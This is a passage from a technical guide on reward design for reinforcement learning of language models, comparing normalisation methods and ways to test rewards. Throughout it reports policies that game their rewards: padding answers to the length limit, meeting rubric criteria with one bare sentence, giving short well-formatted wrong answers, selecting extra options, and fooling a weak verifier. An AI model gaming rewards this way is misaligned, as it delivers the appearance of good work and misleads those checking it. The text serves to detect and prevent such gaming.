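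| Rubric judge | A list of criteria for each prompt | At least one language-model call | Text that mentions every criterion and little else |
| Keywords in order | References and a model to extract keywords | String matching | Lists of keywords |
| Choice between two responses | Pairs of a better and a worse response | String comparison | Lucky guesses, very short replies |

Replacing word overlap with a learned similarity score does not always help. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-L for the larger policy and worse for the smaller one. PrefBERT improved the GPT-4 ratings of both policies with little overhead. It also raised the share of the larger policy's answers with Markdown formatting from 29% to 81%. The annotators found these answers easier to read, but a longer run might produce more formatting than readers want.

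The general reward model had a more serious weakness. By step 60, the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and the longer answers added ten hours to the larger policy's training time. A length reward can prevent this but needs a safeguard against repetition. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts of several thousand words, using a learned writing score and a target length for each prompt. If a prompt called for 3,000 words, an essay received the full length reward between 2,700 and 3,300 words, and half of it at 1,350. The team also penalised repetition, because a policy could reach the target with nearly identical paragraphs. Performance on their writing benchmark rose steadily, but the benchmark's judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which they had built the writing score. They acknowledge that the writing score does not cover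 detailed factual accuracy.

A rubric judge can check the facts and qualities that matter for a particular prompt, but 10,000 prompts with eight rollouts each need at least 80,000 judge calls per pass. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a checklist with GPT-4o-mini as judge scored 37.2 on the 7-billion-parameter model, almost the same as the reward model's 37.3.

Rubrics also fail when an answer can meet each criterion without being good as a whole. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a policy learned to write scientific abstracts with specified attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of experiment. One output was a single short sentence that mentioned every attribute and scored 8 out of 8, although it lacked the detail and style of an abstract. Criteria for length and completeness would catch this case, but the designer has to think of them in advance or notice the problem in the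 outputs.

Jiang and colleagues propose a compromise that applies the longest common subsequence only to important words. Before training, a language model lists the main points of each reference and extracts short keywords for each point, about 15% of the text in total. The content reward for a point is the length of the longest common subsequence of keywords divided by the length of the longer keyword sequence. If the reference has "adults", "blood pressure" and "dizziness", in that order, and a rollout mentions "blood pressure", "adults" and "dizziness", the score is 2/3. Short programs, also written in advance, score style by checking the length and format. The total reward is the average of the content and style scores.

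With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8, the best result among the rewards compared, and training took only 0.71% more computing time than with random rewards. The method's own developers reported this result. A bare list of keywords would still earn full marks for content, so the reward depends heavily on its style checks. It also fails to detect a reversed meaning if "lowers" is not among the keywords.

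Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, score the policy's choice between two responses instead of scoring text. Their method, VMR-RLVR, gives the policy a prompt and two responses in random order, one of which people or another model had preferred. The policy reasons about them and answers A or B, earning 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. The team expected the reasoning learned this way to improve the policy's own writing.

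A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on text-overlap rewards averaged 40.8 on seven open-ended benchmarks, compared with 37.5 when trained with a reward model, but the two runs used mostly different prompts. When both methods drew their prompts from the same dataset, the lead shrank from 3.3 points to 1.8. On a model without reasoning training, it was only 0.5. The preference data alone do not explain the gain, because a standard method that trains directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning, reached 33.8.

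With only two options, the reward often reinforces lucky guesses. The policy can also learn shallow cues, such as a preference for the longer response, if they predict the labels. In preliminary runs with only these questions, the policy's responses became very short because the questions required only a one-letter answer. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a small amount of ordinary writing tasks, scored by a reward model with a weight of 0.1, so the method still needed a learned score for writing.

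## Combining different rewards in one training run

Binary scores, F1 and ROUGE-L all lie between 0 and 1, but they can still have unequal influence in a mixed run. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, a reward's influence depends on how far apart the rollouts in a group score. The scores of a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem differ by 1, while eight summaries of one article may all score within 0.03 of each other.

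### Two groups with the same average

Suppose four rollouts for a mathematics problem score 0, 0, 1 and 1, and four summaries of an article have ROUGE-L scores of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to show a weakness of GRPO with graded rewards. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.01. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±1 in both groups. A ROUGE-L difference of 0.02, which may be noise, therefore counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

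Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, leaves out the division:

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

The advantages are then ±0.5 for mathematics and ±0.01 for the summaries. This avoids magnifying the noise, but the advantages for mathematics are now 50 times as large as those for the summaries. If another article's summaries scored 0.25, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.35, a gap more likely to reflect quality, their advantages would still be only ±0.05.

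Dr. GRPO also gives long responses more weight than GRPO does. GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, so long and short responses have the same total weight. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, typically the maximum length, as Lv and colleagues explain. A 5,000-token math solution then contributes 50 times as many equally weighted terms to the loss as a 100-token summary, which can shift a mixed run further toward mathematics.

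Researchers disagree about which tasks dominate without the division. Lv and colleagues expect graded rewards such as F1 to have the larger variance. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different team from RLAR's), who trained one model on many image and video tasks in *OneThinker*, expect sparse rewards such as those for mathematics to dominate. A simple bound favours the second view. If a reward lies between 0 and 1 and averages μ, its variance is at most μ(1 − μ), and only a binary reward reaches that limit. A binary reward therefore has a larger variance than a graded one with the same average. F1 can dominate only where the policy solves nearly all or nearly none of the binary problems.

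### Changing the divisor

GoLongRL's normalisation divides by a standard deviation for the whole task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_u}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \sigma_u^2}$$

μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of the group for prompt u, and n is the number of prompts from that task in the batch. Lv and colleagues derive this divisor from a bound on the gradient. Without division, the size of a task's update grows roughly with the square root of its average within-group variance, so dividing by that quantity should make the updates similar in size across tasks.

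If a batch contains only the first summary group, σ_task equals that group's own standard deviation, and the advantages are ±1, exactly as in GRPO. If the batch also contains the second summary group, σ_task is √((0.01² + 0.05²)/2) ≈ 0.036. The nearly equal summaries then get ±0.28 and the others ±1.39, so the larger difference counts for more. The method therefore needs several prompts per task in each batch. Summaries are rare in GoLongRL's dataset. Of the 128-prompt batches that contain any, about 70% would contain exactly one, and most summaries would get the same advantages as in GRPO.

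EMA-GRPO, the method in OneThinker, avoids this problem by keeping a running estimate for each task. At every step it updates two averages, one of the task's rewards and one of their squares:

$$m_1 \leftarrow \beta m_1 + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{mean}(r), \qquad m_2 \leftarrow \beta m_2 + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{mean}(r^2)$$

The divisor is √(m₂ − m₁²). With β = 0.99, a batch loses half its weight in the estimate after about 69 updates, so a task with only one prompt in the current batch still gets a divisor based on many earlier prompts. Early in training, while the estimate is still unstable, the code clips advantages to between −5 and 5.

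However, differences between prompts also increase this divisor. The two example articles have average scores of 0.5 and 0.3, perhaps because one reference is easier to match. That gap raises the standard deviation from 0.036 to 0.106 and shrinks the advantages of both groups to about a third of their size. ROUGE-L would lose influence whenever some references are easier to match than others.

TreeRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average, μ, by μ(1 − μ). For binary rewards this is the variance, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the two methods differ even for mathematics. With a success rate of p, a correct rollout gets an advantage of 1/p and a wrong one gets −1/(1 − p). A single correct answer in a group of eight therefore gets +8, compared with +2.65 in GRPO. For the two original groups, the advantages are ±2 and ±0.04. This avoids magnifying noise,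 but the mathematics advantages are still 50 times larger.

Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, rescale the reward itself before GRPO computes the advantage. They trained a model on medical videos from several datasets, and are a different team from the one that compared binary rewards with Jaccard similarity. For each combination of dataset and task, they measure the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) before reinforcement learning. They then replace each score x with

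$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-3\,(x - \text{median})/\text{IQR}\big)}$$

After rescaling, a median answer earns 0.5 on every task. But GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group with two equally common scores gets advantages of ±1 with or without the rescaling. The rescaling matters only for groups with a wider variety of scores, where it spreads out scores near the median and compresses the extremes. It also fails for many binary rewards, because the interquartile range is zero when the model solves more than three-quarters or fewer than one-quarter of the problems.

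The table shows the results of each method on a batch where every mathematics group scores 0, 0, 1, 1 and the two summary groups are those above. The calculations use the population standard deviation and assume that EMA-GRPO's estimate has settled at this batch's values.

| Method | Mathematics | Summaries at 0.49 and 0.51 | Summaries at 0.25 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Dr. GRPO | ±0.5 | ±0.01 | ±0.05 |
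| GoLongRL's normalisation | ±1 | ±0.28 | ±1.39 |
| EMA-GRPO | ±1 | ±0.09 | ±0.47 |
| TreeRPO | ±2 | ±0.04 | ±0.24 |
| MedGRPO | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |

Only GoLongRL's normalisation both balances the two tasks and reduces the weight of summaries with nearly equal rewards. Under any of these methods, a separate filter can remove groups of such summaries. Yang and colleagues discard a group if its highest and lowest rewards differ by no more than 0.1. That would remove both summary groups here, so the threshold would have to be lower for ROUGE-L.

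### What GoLongRL's method achieved

To check the balance between tasks, Lv and colleagues measured the average size of the advantages in each of their nine tasks, then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The result was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO and 0.18 for their own normalisation. This confirms that the normalisation works as intended, but it's weak evidence of better training, because the normalisation equalises the typical size of the advantages by construction.

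Their full method, TMN-Reweight, adds a weight for difficulty. The code estimates how easy a prompt is from p̂, the share of its rollouts that score above a threshold, and computes

$$w = e^{\,0.5 - \hat p}, \qquad \text{threshold} = \alpha\,\mu_u + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{task}}$$

where μ_task is the task's average reward in the batch. It multiplies positive advantages by w and divides negative ones by w. If one rollout in eight is correct, w is 1.45, so the rare success counts for more and the failures for less. If seven are correct, w is 0.69 and the single failure counts for more.

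The weights can have odd effects when rewards are graded. With α = 0.8, the threshold for the summaries scoring 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.48, because the other article lowers the task's average. All four summaries exceed the threshold, so the code treats the prompt as fully solved. The advantage of the better summaries falls from +0.28 to +0.17, and that of the worse ones falls from −0.28 to −0.46. Training then mainly discourages the worse pair, even though its scores are only 0.02 lower.

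The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0 on six long-document benchmarks when trained with the full method, and 62.2 when trained with plain GRPO on the same 8,000 samples. The table lists CorpusQA, which tests reasoning across many documents, separately from the other five.

| Method | Average of six | CorpusQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | 65.1 | 61.6 |
| TMN-Reweight, α = 0 | 61.3 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
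| TMN-Reweight, α = 0.5 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| TMN-Reweight, α = 0.8 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 61.6 |
| TMN-Reweight, α = 1 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 60.7 |

Almost all of the gain comes from CorpusQA. On the other benchmarks, small gains offset a 2-point loss on the retrieval test MRCR. On documents longer than 128,000 tokens, plain GRPO scored slightly higher in all three comparisons. Lv and colleagues also chose α = 0.8 using the same benchmarks, which favours their method.

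The experiments don't show how much each step contributes, because the team never trained with the normalisation alone. Changing α tests only part of the second step. With a binary reward, any threshold between 0 and 1 separates right from wrong answers, so α doesn't affect the update. It can affect only the roughly 21% of samples with graded rewards, yet CorpusQA rose by 9.4 points when α went from 0 to 0.8. Two settings also ended below plain GRPO. With only one score per setting, variation between runs could explain the overall gain of 0.8 points.

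### Evidence for the other methods

EMA-GRPO has the strongest results. Feng and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with three algorithms, after supervised training on worked examples. The range of the accuracy reward varied by task, with a maximum of 1 for locating an object in a picture, 3 for outlining one in a picture and 4 for outlining one in a video.

| Task | Supervised only | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
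|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images and videos | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Finding an event in time | 31.8 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Finding an object in a picture | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Finding an object in time and space | 27.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking an object | 48.1 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Outlining an object | 62.8 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO scored highest on every task, averaging 3.5 points above GRPO and 3.2 above Dr. GRPO. GRPO and Dr. GRPO had similar scores, which suggests that magnified noise and unequal scales hurt performance about equally here. None of these tasks used ROUGE-L, and the comparison does not include GoLongRL's divisor.

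In the MedGRPO experiment, without the rescaling, the score for locating instruments fell from 0.202 to 0.010, and accuracy on questions about surgical safety fell from 90% to 2%. Descriptions of marked regions stayed about as good as before. Su and colleagues attribute the drops to differences in reward level between easy and hard datasets, whose median scores ranged from about 0.12 to 0.5. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO already removes differences in level and scale from each group.

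The format penalty may explain more of the collapse. It multiplies the content score by 0.4 if the code cannot parse the output. With raw scores, an unparseable answer and a well-formed wrong one can both earn 0, so the penalty has no effect. The rescaling turns even a score of 0 into a small positive number, so the penalty can give the unparseable answer the lower reward. The collapse mostly affected tasks that need structured output, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

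TreeRPO scored 2.9 points higher than GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two methods differed in sampling as well as in the divisor. In TreeRPO, the policy branched into eight continuations at each of up to three stages, and each partial solution received the average reward of its continuations. The result is therefore weak evidence about the divisor's effect, and the comparison did not test mixed tasks.

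For a run that combines mathematics, multiple-choice questions and a few summaries, a hybrid that none of these teams tested looks best on arithmetic grounds. It would use GoLongRL's within-group variance, so that differences between references don't matter, and average it over many batches, as EMA-GRPO does, so that rare tasks get a stable divisor.

### Several rewards for one response

A single response can also earn several rewards, for example for correctness, format and length. Most recipes add them up and compute one advantage from the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information. With two rollouts and two binary rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same GRPO advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although in the second case one rollout is better on both rewards.

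GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}$$

where r_{k,j} is reward k for rollout j and w_k is that reward's weight. It then normalises the results across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one is correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are both wrong and badly formatted. The table shows the advantages before the batch step.

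| Rollouts | Total reward | Adding first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, badly formatted | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| 4 wrong, well formatted | 1 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| 3 wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them gives a correct answer and a well-formatted wrong one the same score. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so it scores the correct answer higher because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group.

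GDPO sometimes fails to distinguish rollouts that earn different rewards. If two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every rollout, their normalised values cancel and all advantages are zero. This happens in a three-rollout example that Liu and colleagues present as an improvement, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1).

Separate normalisation also magnifies noise. For example, four rollouts might have correctness scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and ROUGE-L scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49. Adding the two rewards before normalising gives the correct answers +1 and the wrong ones −1. GDPO normalises each reward separately and gives all four rollouts 0, because the 0.02 difference in ROUGE-L cancels the difference in correctness. GDPO therefore suits rewards whose differences are all meaningful, such as binary checks.

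Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 29.3% accuracy, but none of the responses had the correct format.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. When one reward is much easier to earn than the other, changing its weight has little effect because the policy can still earn it on nearly every problem.

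Training worked better when a response earned the easy reward, for length, only if it also earned the hard one, for a correct answer. The table shows the results on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
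| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination made the model's responses both more accurate and shorter. The condition weakened control over length somewhat but improved accuracy about as much as GDPO did.

### When adding valid rewards lowers accuracy

Summing rewards can cause reward hacking even if each one measures something useful. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 of the 3 points.

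For example, in a group of eight, two rollouts are correct but too long and badly formatted (1 point each), three are wrong but short and well formatted (2 points each), and three fail on everything (0 points). GRPO gives the correct answers an advantage of 0, the well-formatted wrong ones +1.15 and the rest −1.15. GDPO also favours the well-formatted wrong answers, with +2.00 against +0.18 for the correct ones. As these wrong answers become more common, correct ones become rare in the groups, and the policy has fewer chances to recover.

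Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It raises a reward's weight if its average is below that of the others, if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. The code multiplies these three signals and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. Suppose accuracy averages 0.1, format and length each average 0.95, all three rewards are binary, and none of the averages is changing. With the team's default settings, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and the others about 0.07 each. A wrong answer that meets the format and length criteria then earns about 0.13, and a correct answer that fails both earns about 2.87.

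The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

All three runs with fixed weights made the model less accurate than before training. AMRP improved accuracy but scored about 24 points lower on format and length than equal weights under GRPO. These results depend on the model. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, and AMRP reached 18.6 with almost no loss in format.

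With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, a correct but untidy answer and a tidy wrong one both earn 1.5, so this setting still does not favour correctness. The tests left out two simpler remedies that would always rank a correct answer above a wrong one. One is to give accuracy a larger weight than format and length combined. The other is to reward format and length only when the answer is correct, which in the example group would give the two correct answers +1.73 and the other six −0.58.

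AMRP is also risky for ROUGE-L because it compares the rewards' averages and assumes they have comparable scales. A ROUGE-L reward that cannot rise much above 0.3 would always seem to lag behind a format reward of 0.95, so AMRP would keep the ROUGE-L weight high even if the summaries were already good.

### Task proportions and order

A task's influence also depends on its number of prompts, even if all tasks have advantages of the same size. Lv and colleagues sample evenly from their whole dataset, which has 25 times as many mathematics samples as summaries. If all groups were like the original two, this 25-fold difference in the number of samples would be in addition to Dr. GRPO's 50-fold difference in advantages.

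GRPO cancels any rescaling of the rewards, so to give ROUGE-L less influence, a designer has to multiply the advantages by a weight or include fewer summaries. Including fewer summaries also saves the compute needed to generate them.

Filtering can unintentionally change the proportions of tasks in a batch. Dynamic sampling discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same score, which are common with binary rewards and rare with ROUGE-L. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics problems that the policy solves 5% of the time, and the other half are summaries. With eight rollouts per prompt, the filter discards 66% of the mathematics groups and almost none of the summaries, so mathematics makes up about a quarter of the batch. Filling a fixed quota for each task prevents this shift but requires more rollouts for the hard tasks.

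Changing the amount of training data for one task can also affect scores on the others. When Feng and colleagues removed the data for finding events in time, the tracking score fell from 73.0 to 67.2 and the video question score fell from 61.1 to 59.5. Su and colleagues found that adding captioning tasks raised the score for locating actions from 0.202 to 0.216 but lowered accuracy on the safety questions from 91.4% to 89.6%. A task with little value of its own may therefore be worth including because it improves others, but a designer can find this out only by also training without it.

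Training on one task after another, as LegalOne does, keeps larger-scale rewards from outweighing smaller ones within a batch. AdamW, the optimiser OneThinker uses, also divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a stage with only small ROUGE-L advantages can still change the policy substantially. However, later stages no longer reward the earlier tasks, so the policy may get worse at them. Mixing some earlier prompts into each later stage reduces this risk but brings back the problem of unequal scales.

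## Testing a reward before and during training

A scoring function runs without a model, so a designer can test it on hand-written answers before training starts. This takes minutes and catches faults that might otherwise appear only after days of training. Later checks are slower because they need real rollouts and someone to read them.

### A test set of worthless answers

Software engineers call this method fuzzing, which means feeding a program awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to reward code. On simple arithmetic problems, a checker that accepted the first number in a response passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. A check for contradictory answers caught none of those 28, and stricter parsing of numbers caught them all. Math-Verify accepted all ten test responses that mentioned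 the right number but didn't give it as the final answer.

The table lists a basic set of tests. The mathematics problem has the answer 3/4, the multiple-choice question has four options, of which A and C are correct, and the text question is the earlier one about closing the old bridge. Each test answer is inside the answer markers, and the scorer should read only the last marked answer. The policy's average is the mean score of the untrained policy's rollouts on the same prompt.

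| Reward | Test answer | Expected score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Nothing | 0 | Above 0 |
| Binary | The prompt, copied | 0 | 1 |
| Binary | "1/2 or 3/4" | 0 | 1 |
| Binary | 3/4, then 1/2 as a second marked answer | 0 | 1 |
| Binary | 0.75 or 6/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Set F1 | All four options | 0.67 | Above the policy's average |
| Set F1 | The prompt, copied with its option letters | 0 | Above 0 |
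| Set F1 | "A, C", then "B, D" as a second marked answer | 0 | Above 0 |
| Set F1 | "A, A" | 0.67 | Above 0.67 |
| Set F1 | "c) and a)" | 1 | Below 1 |
| ROUGE-L | The prompt, copied | 0.46 | Above the policy's average |
| ROUGE-L | The first sentence of the source | 0.63 | Above the policy's average |
| ROUGE-L | A string of common words | 0.40 | Above the policy's average |
| ROUGE-L | The reference, then "unknown" as a second marked answer | 0 | Above 0 |
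| ROUGE-L | The reference in capitals, one word per line | 1 | Below 1 |

Some alarms depend on the policy because a worthless answer gets a positive advantage only if it scores above its group's average. Selecting all four options would get a positive advantage if the policy averages 0.50 on the question, but not if it averages 0.80. The designer should run the test set on a few hundred prompts and record how often each alarm goes off.

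A checker that accepts no faulty outputs may not have evaluated any of them. In Ray's tests, jsonschema, a library that checks structured data, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. The designer should count parsing failures separately from rejections. After each repair, the designer should test new variants of the same faults, since a fix may work only on the examples that prompted it.

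### Checking real rollouts

Hand-written answers cover only the faults that the designer thought of. The next step is to sample about 200 rollouts per task from the untrained policy and have someone label them without seeing their scores. For a binary reward, the designer then counts false positives and false negatives. The resulting error rates are rough estimates. If the sample contains 100 wrong answers and the verifier accepts none of them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%. A flaw that affects 1% of wrong answers would be absent from such a sample 37% of the time.

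A useful test of a graded reward is how often it ranks a worse answer above a better one. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, call this the selection error and count a tie as half an error. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Because the rules are code, they could compute exactly which reasons mattered and give every explanation a true score. They measured the selection error of several scorers that were less expensive to run, using prepared explanations that were accurate, padded or wrong, and then trained the model with each scorer as the reward. The model's true score before this training was 0.73.

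| Scorer | Selection error | True score after training | Steps without a signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score (two runs) | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 | 11 and 24 |
| Language-model judge | 0.09 | 0.87 | 26 |
| Recall of the true reasons | 0.13 | 0.69 | 75 |
| Whether the cited reasons suffice (two runs) | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 | 68 and 51 |
| Whether the decision is right | 0.50 | 0.71 | 137 |

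The judge's selection error comes from an audit on the training tasks, and the others come from a separate set of prepared explanations. In ten repeat runs with other models and software, the sufficiency scorer did 0.02 to 0.10 worse than exact scoring, rather than the original 0.22. The audit is therefore better at predicting what will go wrong than how much damage it will do.

The last column shows why a designer should also measure how often all the rollouts in a group receive the same score. Almost every rollout had the right decision, so a scorer that checked only the decision provided almost no training signal. The designer can check for this before training by sampling groups of the planned size on about 200 prompts per task. If scores are identical within more than half of the groups, the designer should probably change the prompts, the group size or the reward. Exact ties are rare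 with ROUGE-L, so the count should include groups whose scores differ by less than a harmless rewording would change them.

### What to log during training

Rewards need to be logged separately for each task. Summaries are so rare in GoLongRL's dataset that if a policy learned to raise its ROUGE-L score on them from 0.3 to 0.9 by copying, the average reward over all samples would rise by only 0.003.

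| Signal | Typical of learning | Typical of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options selected | Stays near the number of correct options | Rises above it |
| Answer length | Settles after an early change | Climbs to the limit or collapses |
| Share of copied text | Stays near its level before training | Rises with the reward |
| Refusals | Occur mainly where no answer exists | Spread to answerable questions |
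| Unparseable answers | Fall early, while accuracy rises | Fall, while accuracy does not rise |
| Independent metric | Rises with the reward | Stalls or falls |

The independent metric must not be part of the reward. Exact-set accuracy works for set F1, and a stronger judge can work for mathematics. For ROUGE-L, the metric could be a check of names, numbers and negations, or human ratings.

Precision and recall need separate curves because neither answer length nor F1 reliably reveals when a model pads its explanations with extra features. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on the sufficiency scorer, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, while the explanations became shorter, so a log of answer length would not have shown the padding. On real access rules, the padding model had the highest F1 of the models compared, 0.779, because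 its recall of 0.965 made up for its precision of 0.702.

People can read only a few rollouts, and the most informative are those that recently began to earn a reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to answers that a model judge scores against lists of criteria. A stricter panel of judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the judge newly credited during training, rising from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. A random sample of all credited criteria would have shown a weaker trend because it would have included answers that were already good before training.

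*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that detecting wrong answers the verifier accepts requires some information about correctness beyond the verifier's output. Two tasks can have the same prompts and verifier, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some accepted answers are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's output, so both tasks produce the same rewards, gradients and rollouts. An alarm that uses only these records will go off equally often in both. Counting selected options helps only because the designer also knows roughly how many options should be correct.

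One experiment shows how far a verifier's acceptance rate can exceed the model's true accuracy. A small model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the correct two. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had taught the model some of these wrong answers before GRPO, so an ordinary run would probably go wrong more slowly.

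### Diagnosing an invented log

The following invented log describes a policy trained with set F1 as the reward and tested on 500 held-out questions, each with four options, two of them correct.

| Step | Set F1 | Exact set | Precision | Recall | Options selected | Unparseable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 36% | 0.63 | 0.71 | 2.3 | 2% |
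| 200 | 0.77 | 28% | 0.68 | 0.93 | 2.9 | 1% |
| 300 | 0.78 | 12% | 0.66 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 0% |

Up to step 100, exact-set accuracy rises, so the policy is getting better at the task. Better formatting explains about 0.04 of the rise in F1, since 8% more of the answers are readable. After step 100, recall climbs to almost 1 while precision barely changes. The policy now selects about three options although only two are ever correct, which makes it less likely to miss a correct one. The questions are the same at every step, so a change in the data cannot be the cause.

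Rescoring saved answers also tests a proposed fix to the reward with little compute. Suppose that at step 300, 12% of answers are exactly right, 60% add one wrong option, 26% select everything and 2% have one right and one wrong option. Their average Jaccard score is 0.66, compared with 0.58 at step 100, so switching to Jaccard would still have scored the later policy higher. A rule that gives partial credit only to answers without a wrong option correctly ranks the earlier policy higher, with 0.36 at step 100 and 0.12 at step 300.

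### Control runs with uninformative rewards

The independent metric can rise for reasons other than the reward, since training can also make a model's answers tidier or bring out a habit it already had. To measure this, the designer repeats the run with the same prompts and settings but with scores that contain no information about quality. For a binary reward, the code can pick either score with equal probability. For F1 and ROUGE-L, it can shuffle the real scores among the rollouts in each group, which preserves their average and spread. For ROUGE-L, the designer can also score each summary against the reference for a different article to see how much of the gain comes from general style and length.

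The random-reward result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B mentioned earlier comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained the model with GRPO under five binary rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
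| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 7.7 points more than the coin-toss reward did. On AIME 2024, the coin-toss reward raised accuracy by 10.2 points and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the weaker rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better. The uninformative rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models.

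Shao and colleagues found one behavior that explains part of the gain. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, though it could not run the code, and these solutions were more often correct. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Making each response begin with a statement that it would use Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt. That comparison takes little compute and should accompany every control run.

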